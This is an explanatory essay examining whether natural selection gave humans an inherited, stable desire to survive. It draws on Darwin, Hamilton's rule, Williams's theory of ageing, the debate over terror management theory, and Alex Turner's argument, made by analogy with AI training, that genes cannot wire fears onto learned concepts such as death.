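# Did evolution give humans a stable desire to survive?

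## The claim that humans have no stable desire to survive

A desire to survive is a desire for one's own continued life. It is distinct from a desire for food, for air, or to escape a bear, although satisfying those desires will usually keep a person alive. Most people assume that humans have a desire to survive and that evolution gave it to them. Some writers in philosophy and evolutionary psychology think humans have no such desire, or at least no robust inherited one. Some have the same doubt about a desire for the species to continue, as C. S. Lewis did in the 1940s.

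Every ancestor of every living person, back to single cells, survived long enough to reproduce. This undisputed fact is the usual basis for assuming that humans have a strong desire to live, but it shows only that those ancestors had traits that kept them alive long enough. Most of them had no brain, and a cell that swims away from a toxin survives without wanting anything. Whether any of them wanted to stay alive depends on what went on inside them, which their survival alone doesn't show.

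### What a trait is for and what its bearer wants

Hunger is the easiest case. Charles Darwin, in *The Descent of Man* (second edition, 1874), supposed that hunger and the pleasure of eating first arose because they induced animals to eat. Animals that felt hunger ate, survived and bred, so hunger spread. A hungry animal wants food and need not know that food keeps it alive. Humans do know this and can plan accordingly, but their hunger is the same drive. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a slice of Swiss cheese. Evolution supplied the author's hunger, and the author worked out that he could get the cheese from the fridge.

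Sexual desire spread because it led to children, but people who feel it often try to avoid having children. As the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), humans have no instinctive revulsion against condoms, and sex can be pleasurable whether or not it could lead to conception. An essay in *Discover* magazine makes the same point about birds, arguing that a bird that mates outside its pair is trying to have sex, not to produce offspring, because birds don't know that one leads to the other.

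So an effect can explain why a desire exists without being part of what the desire is for. It does not follow that survival is such an effect. Contraception has separated sex from reproduction thoroughly enough for anyone to see which one people wanted. Nothing has separated eating, breathing and running away from staying alive to the same degree, so it is much harder to tell whether people want to survive or only want to do these things.

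This claim applies a more general argument from evolutionary psychology. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Evolutionary Psychology*, that school took shape in the late 1980s, when the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby joined the anthropologist Donald Symons in California. Many biologists then described organisms as striving to maximise their inclusive fitness, meaning their effect on the spread of their genes through their own offspring and those of their relatives. Drawing on Symons, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) objected in *The Past Explains the Present* that present circumstances cannot have shaped a present organism. Past selection built a set of mechanisms, and the organism runs them whether or not they still help spread its genes. Some brain mechanisms do pursue goals, in that they steer behaviour until the world matches a state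 represented in the brain. Tooby and Cosmides argued that because evolution also involves feedback, it looks a little like a goal-seeker, and people then attribute its "goal" to organisms.

Tooby and Cosmides's best-known sentence on the subject comes from *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992): "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." They go on to explain that selection cannot tailor an individual's behaviour to the particular situation it is in, a passage quoted in the LessWrong Wiki's entry *Adaptation executors*. Yudkowsky turned the sentence into a slogan with his essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007).

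His example there is the taste bud. Its cause is many generations of ancestors who liked sugar, ate it and had children. Its shape is a molecular sensor wired to circuits that make the eater want more sugar. Its consequence, where chocolate is cheap and plentiful, may be fewer children. Sweetness served as a proxy, a cue that correlated with survival or reproduction in ancestral conditions and that the organism evolved to respond to. Only the shape is inside the person. The claim that humans desire to survive is about shape, whereas their descent from a long line of survivors is evidence about cause.

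The slogan refutes a bad argument for a desire to survive, but it doesn't show that people lack one, because a liking for being alive could be one of the adaptations that people execute. The *Discover* essay rejects outright the idea that people strive to spread their genes, but it still counts life and health among the things that genes make people enjoy. It also allows for a desire not to be killed by a jealous rival.

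### Three claims under one sentence

An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake, while a derived desire is a desire for something because it serves other things one wants. A man who wants to live until his daughter's wedding, and would not much mind dying the week after, has a derived desire to survive. A stable desire stays directed at the same thing and keeps its strength over time, across circumstances and against competing motives. Whether a desire is intrinsic does not determine whether it is stable. A craving for salt is intrinsic but may be gone in an hour, while a woman with many projects can have a very steady derived desire to live, since nearly all of them depend on her being alive.

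"Humans have no stable desire to survive" can mean different things. The absence claim is that humans have no desire to survive at all. Taken literally, this is false, because the father waiting for the wedding wants to live until then. The version worth discussing is about intrinsic desire. On this version, nobody wants to go on living for its own sake, and what looks like that desire is a combination of fears, appetites and attachments.

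The acquisition claim is that people want to live but do not inherit the desire. They acquire it either by learning that death exists and working out what they would lose by dying, or by picking up the attitude from other people. The weakness claim is that selection did produce a desire to survive, but other motives easily outweigh it.

A writer can easily argue for one of these claims and end up asserting another. The weakness claim includes an inherited desire, which contradicts the acquisition claim. It also differs from the absence claim, because a motive has to exist before anything can outweigh it. Those who reply to the sceptics largely do so by accepting that the desire is acquired or weak and denying that this makes it absent.

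### The concept argument

One line of reasoning for the sceptical view turns on what ancestors could think about.

1. To desire its own survival, a creature must be able to represent its own life as going on or ending. (Conceptual.)
2. For nearly all of evolutionary history, human ancestors could not represent this. (Empirical.)
3. Natural selection could not instil a desire for something that ancestors could not represent. (Partly conceptual, partly empirical.)
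4. Since some ancestors came to represent it, selection has not built a desire around the new concept. (Empirical.)
5. Therefore humans have no inherited desire to survive.

Premise 1 fits Tooby and Cosmides's account of goals, in which a goal is a state that some mechanism in the organism represents. A critic can reject the premise by counting all the fears and appetites that keep an animal alive as its desire to survive. No experiment bears on that choice, since it is about what the word "desire" means. But under the critic's definition, the cell that swims away from the toxin starts to count as having a desire to survive. Critics can also dispute how rich the representation must be. A creature has a minimal concept of death if it understands that a dead animal no longer acts and will not act again. Premise 2 is much harder to defend if the creature only has to be able to apply that concept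 to itself than if it must understand that death will end its own experience.

The demanding version has support from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey. He writes that humans at some point came to understand, as no other animal does, that death ends a person's bodily and mental presence in the world. In *Is terror management theory dying?* (2007), Nicolas Baumard quotes a similar judgement from the evolutionary psychologists Carlos Navarrete and Dan Fessler. They wrote that salmon may fear predators but almost certainly don't fear death, so it makes sense to speak of an instinct to avoid predators but not of an instinct to survive.

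Part of premise 3 is close to a truism, since selection cannot attach a desire to a representation that no brain contains. Whether genes could prepare a brain to want something it will only later learn to think about is a separate question, which depends on how genomes build brains (Alex Turner has argued that genomes have no direct access to learned concepts). Discussions of this premise often draw on Yudkowsky's explanation of why people do not pursue inclusive fitness. He observes in *Thou Art Godshatter* that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, and that when brains capable of general planning appeared, they planned how to get things that were already rewarding, such as sugar and sex. He grants that a creature that reasoned purely towards fitness is possible in principle, but argues that evolution does not redesign a working brain from scratch.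 Death also leaves a corpse, so it is much easier to notice than inclusive fitness, which biologists needed generations of theory to identify.

Premise 4 is easy to leave out, but the argument fails without it, because what was impossible for fish may be possible for people. Humphrey, who supplies good support for premise 2, also gives a reason to doubt premise 4 in his abstract. He suggests that once humans understood death, those in physical or mental pain might choose to kill themselves, and he calls this consequence potentially devastating. If the danger was real, people who clung to life for any heritable reason would have left more descendants than people who did not, and selection could have favored them as soon as humans understood death. How far selection got would depend on how long it had, how often people in pain killed themselves, and how much inherited variation there was.

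### The conflict argument

The other line of reasoning sets ancestors aside and looks at conduct.

1. A desire is robust only if it usually prevails when it conflicts with other strong motives. (Conceptual.)
2. Appetite, sex and care for children often lead people to risk, shorten or give up their lives. (Empirical.)
3. In those cases the people understood the risk, so a desire to survive, if they had one, was in play and lost. (Empirical.)
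4. Therefore humans have no robust desire to survive.

Examples for premise 2 are easy to find. The *Discover* essay mentions people who forgo food to buy heroin and people who eat themselves into an early grave. But such examples are a poor measure of how often the desire to survive loses to other desires, because nobody records the ordinary cases where it wins, such as a hungry man waiting for traffic to pass before he crosses to a bakery. Premise 3 is shakier still. Someone who overeats for thirty years may never have weighed the risk of dying against the pleasure of eating, in which case the overeating doesn't show that appetite was stronger than the desire to survive.

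The case of hunger counts against premise 1. People often override their hunger to diet or keep a religious fast, and nobody infers that humans lack a stable desire for food. A sceptic who wants a stricter standard for survival has to state and defend it before counting cases. Even then, the argument would show only that the desire to survive is weak. To show that it is absent, the sceptic would also have to argue that people's having no such desire best explains why they so often put other things ahead of survival. The concept argument is the natural place to look for that further step, at least for an inherited desire, which is presumably why the two arguments so often appear together.

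### Darwin on instincts that conflict

Darwin had most of the materials for the conflict argument in *The Descent of Man*, but he was using them to explain conscience, and in particular why a man who has saved himself and let another person die bitterly regrets it. He answered that instincts differ in persistence as well as strength. Hunger and vengeance fade once satisfied, and people can hardly recall them with full vividness. Sympathy and concern for what others think are always present in a social animal. Darwin grouped self-preservation with hunger because it "is not felt except in the presence of danger", as he had already written in the first edition, and he noted that many cowards think themselves brave until they meet an enemy.

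Darwin's most striking case is the swallow. Maternal instinct is strong enough to make timid birds face great danger, against the instinct of self-preservation. Yet late in autumn, swallows, house martins and swifts often fly south and leave their young to die in the nest. Darwin thought that the maternal instinct is probably stronger than the urge to migrate while the mother sits on her nestlings. But the urge to migrate is more persistent, and she leaves at a moment when her young are out of sight. A motive can therefore determine what an animal does without being the strongest, if it is active at the right time.

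Darwin found the same variety in people. A timid young mother will face the greatest danger for her own infant but not for a stranger's. A boy who has never risked his life for anyone may jump into a torrent to save someone he does not know, while a timid man may be unable to do as much for his own child. Darwin still thought it untenable that the social instincts in humans are stronger than self-preservation, hunger, lust or vengeance.

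Darwin's remark about danger supports the sceptics less than they might like, because he was describing a feeling, and a desire can last while nobody feels it, as a miser still wants his money when he is asleep. Darwin's description of the instinct is more useful to them. He writes of fear "which leads to self-preservation" and which in some animals is directed at particular enemies, so the animal is responding to the enemy, and survival is the result. He also says that young salmon "unintentionally" commit suicide when they leap out of fresh water where they could have gone on living. His evidence was anecdotal, and he could judge an instinct's strength only by watching which behaviour won out.

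### Self-preservation as the basic motive

The contrary view is far older than Darwin. Thomas Hobbes held in *De Cive* (1642) that every man shuns death as the greatest natural evil, as necessarily as a stone falls. In *Leviathan* (1651) he concluded that nobody can give up the right to resist an attacker who means to kill him. Baruch Spinoza went further in his *Ethics* (1677), arguing that each thing strives as far as it can to persist in its own being, and that this striving is its essence. For him, human desire is the same striving in a creature that is conscious of it.

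Spinoza's version is harder for the sceptic to attack because it answers both arguments. Striving requires no concept of death, so all our ancestors could have had it, even if it became conscious only at the end of the lineage. Hunger and love are forms of this striving, on his view, rather than separate motives that could override it. When a person destroys himself, Spinoza held, outside causes have overpowered him. But stones also strive in Spinoza's sense, so this striving is not a desire for one's own continued life. And if a mother's love counts as an outside cause whenever she dies for her child, no possible counterexample could refute the theory.

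A more modest defence, which doesn't need the metaphysics, is that almost anything a person wants for next year requires being alive next year. Anyone who makes plans and understands death therefore has a reason to want to live. This would give nearly everyone a derived desire to survive, often a steady one, whether or not natural selection produced one directly. It leaves open whether anyone still wants to live once they have no plans.

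Terror management theory, which traces self-esteem and much of culture to the fear of death, is a modern theory similar to Hobbes's view. David Buss (1997), in *Human Social Motivation in Evolutionary Perspective*, objected that self-preservation cannot be the "master motive" of any organism, because survival matters in evolution only so far as it promotes reproduction. But as Tooby and Cosmides had argued, we cannot infer what an organism wants just from what evolution selects for. Buss's argument is still a reason to doubt that organisms have a desire to survive so strong that they act on it even when doing so means losing most of their descendants.

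## What natural selection favours when survival and reproduction conflict

Natural selection happens when individuals with one version of a gene leave more copies of it than individuals with another version leave of theirs. Living longer increases the number of copies only if the individual uses the extra time to breed or to help relatives breed. Suppose plain peacocks live ten years and father two chicks a year, while peacocks with long tails father six a year but live only five years because predators catch them sooner. A long-tailed male fathers thirty chicks in his life and a plain one twenty. If sons inherit their fathers' tail length, long tails will spread even though they halve the birds' lives.

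Buss used the peacock's plumage to show that selection can favour traits that shorten life, and he thought competitive risk-taking in men was another. In his account, ancestral men who avoided certain risks failed to win the status and resources that attracted mates, so they left fewer descendants. Men die about seven years earlier than women, which he took as a sign that this risk-taking shortens their lives. The gap is weak evidence on its own, since men and women also differ in physiology and in how much they smoke.

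Conflicts like the peacock's are the exception, because most of what keeps an animal alive also helps it to breed, and an animal that dies young leaves no offspring. A gene that cut the risk of dying before adulthood by one percentage point would raise its bearer's expected reproduction by at least 1%. In the simplest model of selection, a gene with a 1% advantage goes from 1% to 99% of the copies in the population in about 920 generations, or 23,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. So selection for staying alive can be strong, at least when staying alive doesn't reduce reproduction.

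### Hamilton's rule and a risky rescue

In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection favours helping a relative at a cost to oneself. A gene that disposes its bearer to help will spread if

rB > C

B is the benefit to the relative and C is the cost to the helper, both measured in reproduction. The r stands for relatedness, roughly the chance that the relative carries the same copy of a gene as the helper through shared descent. It is 0.5 for a parent and child or for full siblings, 0.25 for an aunt and her niece, and 0.125 for first cousins.

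Suppose a boy will drown in a river unless his mother goes in after him. If she does, he will live, but she has a 20% chance of drowning. The simplest method is to count copies of one rare gene that she carries. Her son has it with probability 0.5, so rescuing him saves 0.5 copies on average (r is 0.5 and B is one life). The copies in her own body don't count, because she will die eventually anyway. Her death lowers the count only by preventing her from having more children.

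If she would have had one more child, the expected loss from attempting the rescue is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 copies. That is less than the 0.5 copies saved with the child, so selection favours going in. If she would have had six more children, the expected loss is 0.2 × 6 × 0.5 = 0.6 copies, and selection favours staying on the bank. More generally, selection favours the rescue if a mother who expects n more children has a risk of dying below 1/n. This threshold is 50% for a mother who expects two more children and about 17% for a mother who expects six.

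These sums rest on several assumptions:

- The boy is her own, nobody else can reach him, and he survives even if she drowns.
- None of her other children depends on her. If a mother expects one more child but also has five small ones who would die without her, her cost is 0.6, the same as for the mother who expects six.
- The boy is as likely to grow up and have children as any later child would be. If each later baby had only half his chance, six of them would be worth three of him. The cost would fall to 0.3, and selection would favour the rescue after all.
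- The population is neither growing nor shrinking. In a growing population a child who is alive now counts for more than one born in ten years, because his descendants start to multiply sooner.

Under these assumptions, we can compare three mothers who differ only in how much they want to stay alive. The numbers are the change in expected gene copies compared with staying on the bank.

| The mother's disposition | Expects one more child | Expects six more children |
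|---|---|---|
| Never risks her life | 0 | 0 |
| Always attempts the rescue | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Attempts it only when rB > C | +0.4 | 0 |

A mother whose desire to survive overrides everything else gives up, on average, 0.4 copies of her genes when she expects one more child. She would stay on the bank even if her risk of drowning were one in a thousand. A mother who always jumps in leaves more copies on average than one who always stays, if more than a fifth of these emergencies happen to mothers who expect one more child and the rest to mothers who expect six. A mother whose desire to survive depends on how many more children she expects does at least as well as the other two in both situations.

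A mother's desire to live can still be very strong. If she could expect to have one more child, she would run a 20% risk of dying to save her son, a niece or, just barely, a first cousin. Her relatedness to the cousin is 0.125, slightly more than the expected loss of 0.1 (the 20% risk times her relatedness of 0.5 to the future child). She would not run that risk for a cousin's child (relatedness of about 0.06), and she would run no risk for a stranger unless she could expect something in return.

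Mothers don't do this arithmetic. Selection could only produce responses to proxies, such as the mother's age, the child's health, or the presence of other small children. Darwin's swallows, which abandon a late brood and fly south, fit the rule fairly well. Nestlings that can't yet fly in late autumn have little chance of living, and a mother that migrates may breed again next year.

In a commentary, the psychologist Reuben Baron asked what a mother's motive is when she risks her life for her child, and whether kin selection is the same thing as an instinct to preserve life. Kin selection is the process that Hamilton's rule describes, not an instinct. The mother's motive is her love for her child, which is presumably a product of kin selection.

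### Why bodies wear out

The American biologist George Williams used the same kind of accounting in 1957 to explain ageing. Even an animal that never aged would eventually be killed by an accident, an infection or a predator. Fewer bearers of any gene are therefore alive at later ages, so its effects late in life make less difference to how many copies they leave. This means a gene that helps its bearers early in life can spread even if it harms them later. Williams imagined a gene that helps bone harden in a growing animal and later hardens its arteries. Biologists call this antagonistic pleiotropy; pleiotropy means that one gene has several effects.

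A gene that increases reproduction can spread even if it kills its bearers later in life. Suppose a bird has an 80% chance of surviving from each breeding season to the next and raises one chick a season. Birds that reach their first season will then raise five chicks on average over their lives. Only 11% of them reach an eleventh season, so the seasons after the tenth contribute an average of 0.54 chicks. Now suppose a gene lets its bearers raise 15% more chicks each season but kills them all after their tenth. They will raise 5.13 chicks on average, slightly more than birds without the gene, so the gene will spread.

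If the birds' chance of surviving each year were 95%, they could expect twenty chicks, twelve of them after the tenth season. The lethal gene would then cut the total to about nine, so it would soon disappear. Williams therefore predicted that species with low adult death rates would age slowly. Birds and bats, which can fly away from many predators, do tend to live much longer than ground mammals of the same size, although later theorists showed that the prediction doesn't hold under all conditions.

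Buss described this branch of biology as explaining "mechanisms that lead to premature death", but in Williams's theory ageing did not evolve in order to kill animals. Death in old age is a side effect of traits that make them vigorous in youth. Ageing is not direct evidence about desires, since arteries harden whatever a person wants, but the same trade-off applies to motives. A taste for danger that helps people win mates at twenty can spread even if it kills many of them by forty.

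By the same reasoning, the evolutionary value of staying alive depends on age. Biologists call it reproductive value, the number of offspring an individual of a given age can still expect to have, relative to others in the population. In humans it rises through childhood, because a girl of twelve has already survived the years in which many children used to die. It peaks at about the age when people start to have children, and then falls. If a woman can expect six more children at twenty but only one more at forty, dying at twenty reduces her expected offspring far more.

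Natural selection can favour a woman's survival after menopause because she can still help her children and grandchildren survive. Human children need care for many years, and grandmothers often provide it. A grandmother whose help saves two grandchildren who would otherwise have died adds an average of 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 copies of each of her genes, as many as if she had borne another child. Williams suggested that menopause evolved because an ageing mother did better to look after the children she had than to risk another birth.

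The desire to live need not fade at the same rate as reproductive value. Selection on the very old is weak, so it has little power to remove a desire that was useful at twenty-five. A gene that switched the desire off at eighty would give its carriers almost no advantage. If people of eighty want to live as much as people of thirty do, they may have kept the desire from their youth.

### Terror management theory and its critics

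Hamilton and Williams start from reproduction and value survival only as far as it serves that purpose, whereas terror management theory starts from survival. The psychologists Sheldon Solomon, Jeff Greenberg and Tom Pyszczynski developed the theory from the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker, who published *The Denial of Death* in 1973. In *Death Denial*, Parry (2015) describes Solomon's first presentation of the theory, at a ski lodge in Utah in 1984, where at least half the audience left before he finished.

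*On the Compatibility of Terror Management Theory and Perspectives on Human Evolution* (Landau, Solomon and colleagues, 2007) argues that humans, like other species, have many biological dispositions that favour staying alive. Humans also evolved the ability to think about themselves and the distant future, which was useful in many ways but let them see that they will certainly die, perhaps at any moment. The paper argues that this knowledge conflicts with their desire for continued life and creates a constant potential for severe anxiety, which people keep down by believing in a culture's account of the world and living up to its standards. Doing so promises them an afterlife or at least a part in something that will outlast them.

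Supporters of terror management theory have run hundreds of experiments on how reminders of death change people's attitudes, but the dispute over whether evolution could have produced the motive it proposes is mostly theoretical. Buss asked why awareness of death should cause terror, when it might just as well have led people to plan their lives carefully or have as much sex as possible. He also thought that if terror interfered with daily life, selection could have produced a simpler remedy than half a dozen elaborate psychological defences.

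Buss's more basic complaint was that an adaptation has to solve a problem of survival or reproduction. Someone who feels calmer about death but behaves the same has no more food or children than before. Buss allowed that a mechanism that reduced anxiety could evolve, but only if the reduction helped people survive or reproduce.

Pyszczynski once found a lump on his neck, and a doctor told him that it might be lymphoma. According to Parry, he thought about finding the best cancer specialist, although his own theory seemed to predict that he would think about his self-esteem or his cultural beliefs. The lump turned out to be a cyst, and he and his colleagues revised the theory to say that people respond practically to conscious thoughts of death and turn to culture and self-esteem when the thoughts are at the edge of awareness. Selection could most easily have favoured the practical response,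 because it can keep a person alive.

Navarrete and Fessler argued against a survival instinct in *Normative Bias and Adaptive Challenges* (2005). *Is terror management theory dying?* reports their point that Alaskan salmon with such an instinct would stay in the ocean during the breeding season, but the salmon swim up streams where grizzly bears wait on the banks. Navarrete and Fessler took an instinct to be a mechanism that produces a set response to a particular kind of stimulus, and no single response keeps an animal alive in every danger. They also thought it would be astonishing if selection had produced an anxiety that paralysed people until they talked themselves out of it, because the function of anxiety is to make an animal deal with a threat.

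The salmon example rules out an overriding survival instinct, but not a weaker one. A salmon that stays at sea leaves no offspring, so its survival there does nothing to spread its genes, however long it lives. Any aversion to death it had would need to give way in the breeding season. A woman who avoids a danger this year, by contrast, can have a child next year and several more after that, so selection would favour far more caution in her than in a salmon swimming upstream.

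Landau and colleagues replied that by this standard there could be no instinct for language, sociability or aggression either, since these are just as general. The reply weakens Navarrete and Fessler's definition, because children inherit whatever lets them learn any human language, so selection can produce very general traits. But learning a language is one task, whereas staying alive depends on many, such as running from a leopard and digesting a meal, which have little in common except that both prolong life. A general motive to stay alive would help only an animal that could work out which actions prolong its life. Humans can do this but salmon can't, so salmon are a poor guide to humans on this point.

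The theory's defenders have their own difficulty in getting from a disposition to a desire. Landau and colleagues write that humans are "biologically predisposed in many ways toward continued life". Navarrete and Fessler could agree, because fear of predators, hunger and thirst are all dispositions of that kind. But a few sentences later, Landau and colleagues write of a "desire for continued life", which is supposed to conflict with the knowledge of death. A wish to go on living does conflict with knowing that one will die in bed at eighty, but a fear of bears doesn't. The defenders could fall back on the acquisition claim, but then their theory wouldn't support the idea that humans inherit a desire to survive.

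### Could terror of death have spread?

The evolutionary psychologist Lee Kirkpatrick wrote a critique with Navarrete in 2006 called *Reports of My Death Anxiety Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*. He later told Parry that if self-awareness had brought a debilitating terror of death, selection would have removed the mutations that produced self-awareness before people could invent religion and be rescued by it. Solomon, Greenberg and Pyszczynski hold that the knowledge of death was a by-product of self-awareness, and that groups with the most convincing stories about an afterlife coped best and passed on their genes.

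Kirkpatrick's argument works only if the terror reduced reproduction more than self-awareness increased it. Suppose that better planning raised a person's expected reproduction by 10% and dread lowered it by 4%. Self-awareness would still have spread, for the same reason that Williams's gene for strong bones and hard arteries can spread. Terror management theorists therefore strengthen Kirkpatrick's objection when they stress how crippling the terror would have been. They also have to explain why selection didn't reduce the terror while leaving self-awareness in place.

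The physician and biologist Ajit Varki accepts that the terror would have been too harmful, and builds a theory on it. Varki (2019), in *Did Human Reality Denial Breach the Evolutionary Psychological Barrier of Mortality Salience?*, starts from a question the geneticist Danny Brower asked him in 2005: why have elephants, dolphins, apes and crows not developed minds like ours, when they are intelligent and social and their lineages have been around for tens of millions of years? Varki proposes that any animal that fully understood other minds would also realise that others die, and then that it would die too. The resulting fear would have lowered its reproduction "by favoring personal survival over reproduction". He thinks human ancestors got past this barrier because they happened to evolve a capacity to deny unpleasant facts at about the same time as they came to fully understand other minds.

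Varki is right that an overriding desire to survive would have put the animals in his theory at a disadvantage, like the mother who never leaves the bank. But a fear of death doesn't have to override everything else, and inherited variation in its strength would have let selection weaken it without denial. He concedes that no experiment could directly falsify his theory. Humphrey considered the same moment in prehistory, but worried instead that people who understood death would choose it too readily. Both argue from what a newly self-aware creature would probably feel, which nobody can check.

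Navarrete and Fessler offered another explanation for why people cling to their group's beliefs after a reminder of death. They argued that people under threat need allies, and that showing loyalty to the group is a way to get them. In *Death Concerns and Other Adaptive Challenges*, Costa Rican participants who imagined being isolated or needing help became more supportive of their group's ideology, while participants reminded of death did not. Hart (2019), in *What's Death Got to Do With It?*, finds this kind of account hard to rebut but doubts that it explains why cultures everywhere have comforting beliefs, such as the belief that the world is just. This disagreement doesn't settle whether people want to live, because someone could defend their group purely to keep allies and still want to stay alive.

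### How steady such a desire would be

Hamilton's rule implies that humans do not normally inherit a desire to survive that overrides every other motive. Some individuals may have such a desire because of a rare mutation or an unusual upbringing, but people who put some relatives' lives above their own safety would have left more descendants. The rule is compatible with a desire to survive that nearly always overrides other motives, since facing most dangers brings no benefit worth a serious risk of death.

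It is harder to say whether such a desire would be stable. If a mother's wish to live were always just strong enough to stop her taking a 20% risk for her son, she would stay on the bank whether she expected one more child or six. If it were slightly weaker, she would go in both times. To follow the rule in both situations, something in her has to change as her prospects change. It could be her desire to survive, which would then vary with her age and circumstances and so be less than fully stable. Or her attachment to the boy might grow as her chances of having another child shrink, while her wish to live stayed the same. She would behave the same way in either case. She may also not follow the rule very closely, because jumping in when she expects six more children reduces her expected copies by only 0.1 and the situation can't have come up often.

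Counting gene copies also can't distinguish a woman who wants to go on living from one who is merely afraid of deep water. If both love their sons, and one woman's fear gives way at the same point as the other's wish to live, they will make the same choices at the river and leave the same number of descendants. They would act differently only in a danger that sets off none of their inherited fears, such as a painless disease that a doctor has to tell them about. Only the woman who wants to live would have a reason to seek treatment. Pyszczynski's lump was a danger of this kind, and he wanted a specialist, which shows that he wanted to live but not whether he inherited the desire or worked out for himself what he stood to lose.

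## Whether genes could give a person a fear of death itself

Pyszczynski wanted a specialist to look at the lump on his neck because he thought it might kill him, even though it looked nothing like a leopard or a cliff. If he inherited that reaction, his genes must have helped build a brain in which the thought of dying is itself unpleasant. Unlike a fear of heights, such a fear is close to a desire to survive, because both are about whether one's own life continues.

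According to the concept argument, genes could not give a person a fear of death itself, but people give two reasons for this. The historical reason is that for most of evolutionary history no animal could think about its own death, so animals could not differ in how much the thought troubled them, and selection had no differences to act on. Navarrete and Fessler's remark that salmon fear predators but not death fits this reasoning, since a salmon can sense a bear but not death.

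This reason gets weaker the longer people have understood death, because selection has had more time to favour those who feared it more. A gene with a 1% advantage needs about 23,000 years to spread, and humans have probably understood death for longer than that, although nobody knows when they began to. A trait that needs many new genes working together would take much longer. The historical version therefore suggests that any inherited fear of death would be crude, but it can't rule one out.

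The developmental version of the argument starts from the fact that babies have no concept of death. Each child forms one from what it sees and is told, and where the brain stores it depends on learning. To make the thought of death frightening, a gene would have to act on a concept that doesn't exist while the brain is being built and that ends up in a different place in every person. If no gene can do that, it makes no difference whether humans have understood death for ten thousand years or a million.

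### The concept of a tree and the concept of death

Alex Turner, then a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, set out the developmental version in a July 2022 essay. He works on AI alignment, the attempt to give AI systems the aims that people intend. In his example, engineers want to build an AI that values trees, and they expect it to learn a concept of a tree much like their own. That concept doesn't exist until the AI is trained, and nobody can predict where it will form in a very large network of artificial neurons, or what form it will take. So the engineers can't write a program in advance that inspects the trained network and reliably counts the trees in the AI's model of the world.

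Turner argued that a genome is in the same position as the engineers' program, because it is fixed before the brain has learned anything.

1. A person's knowledge of the world is probably in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain.
2. The fine wiring of the cortex is probably close to random at first, and learning shapes it.
3. Learned concepts therefore form in places, and in a neural code, that nobody could predict from the genes. Even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person.
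4. So genes cannot specify a circuit that fires when a person is thinking about death and stays silent when they aren't.
5. So genes cannot make people afraid of death by connecting such a circuit to fear.

Turner contrasted concepts with sensory cues. The nerve cells that carry signals out of the eye develop in predictable places, so genes can wire a circuit to them that responds to a particular pattern of light. His example is a circuit that detects cute faces and produces a feeling of reward. The blink reflex is a similar case. Babies have it at birth, despite having no use for it in the womb, but they are not born with a fear of dying.

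Common human fears fit this contrast well. Buss listed snakes, spiders, darkness, heights and strangers, and argued that human anxiety is tailored to particular hazards of ancestral life. A person can see a snake or a steep drop, and can notice that it is dark. Even the fear of snakes may not be inherited directly. Some researchers now think that people inherit a tendency to pay attention to snake-like shapes, which makes the fear easy to learn.

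A possible objection to Turner's argument is that concepts form in predictable places relative to one another. The brain first learns to detect edges, then shapes, then people, and each stage might lie at a standard distance from the one before. Genes could then place a circuit where the concept of a person usually forms. Turner replied that people born blind develop very differently organised brain areas, so their concept of a person presumably forms somewhere else. If concern for others depended on a circuit in the usual place, people born blind would lack some of that concern, but they don't. Turner concluded that no such circuit exists, or that it matters very little.

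A reader objected that nobody knows how the anatomy of a brain corresponds to its concepts. A blind person's concept of a person might be in exactly the same place as everyone else's, even if the tissue around it has a different function. The objection is fair, since Turner inferred the concept's location and nobody has measured it. But a concept of death would probably vary at least as much as a concept of a person. A blind child has to learn about death from touch, conversation and noticing that someone no longer answers.

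Turner argued that at least one of three things must be true: genes reach learned concepts by a method that AI engineers could copy, they do it by a method that engineers can't copy, or they can't reach most of the interesting concepts in a human mind. He thought the last was by far the most likely. He first gave a chance of under 4% that evolution had built a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people. After a conversation with Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, he gave about an 8% chance that genes reach several interesting mental events, then lowered this to 3% at the end of August.

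The last change was partly due to an old dispute about chicks. Konrad Lorenz had held that chicks peck by instinct. In the 1950s the psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected, citing work by Zing-Yang Kuo, who had traced pecking to movements chicks make inside the egg. Turner took this to show that behaviour which looks hard-wired often isn't. But nearly every chick still ends up pecking, so genes can reliably produce a behaviour that has to develop in stages. A fear of death could also develop in stages and still be inherited. Turner's percentages are his own estimates of how plausible one mechanism, a dedicated circuit, is. He accepted that genes indirectly shape the whole adult brain, including what people come to value.

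### Does the argument rule out too much?

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thought Turner's argument would also rule out the evolution of hearts and spines. Spines evolved even though no process copies the design of an adult spine back into DNA. Genes vary, bodies vary with them, and the variants that work best spread. Miller saw no reason why a fear of death couldn't evolve in the same way. He compared Turner's reasoning to what Richard Dawkins calls an argument from failure of imagination, in which someone who can't see how evolution produced something concludes that it didn't.

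However, selection can only act on variants that mutations produce, and a fear of death would be harder for them to produce than a spine. The cells of a growing spine respond to chemical signals from neighbouring cells, which are in much the same place in every embryo. A circuit for fearing death would have to connect to a pattern of brain activity that appears years after birth and differs from child to child. Turner also expected evolution to take easier routes where they existed. A fear of heights and a dislike of rotten meat prevent many early deaths, and both can start from sensory signals.

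Miller's second reply was that animals have many adaptations for avoiding death. Jumping spiders have extra eyes that detect predators coming from behind, and many prey animals have eyes on the sides of their heads, so they can see almost all the way round. Miller said that features like these encode a fear of death. They do help to prevent death, but a spider could have such eyes and feel no fear. His usage makes every defence a fear of death, much as some critics of the concept argument count every appetite that keeps an animal alive as a desire to survive.

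Turner answered with a hypothetical example in which an undercurrent drowns frogs. Frogs can't sense it directly, but adults learn from experience which waters have it. Selection might never produce frogs with an inherited fear of the undercurrent, and a biologist who listed their many successful defences would not notice that one was missing. So a list of successful adaptations can't settle the question. Turner's own claim is also hard to test by observing animals, because a frog that lacks a defence looks much like any other frog.

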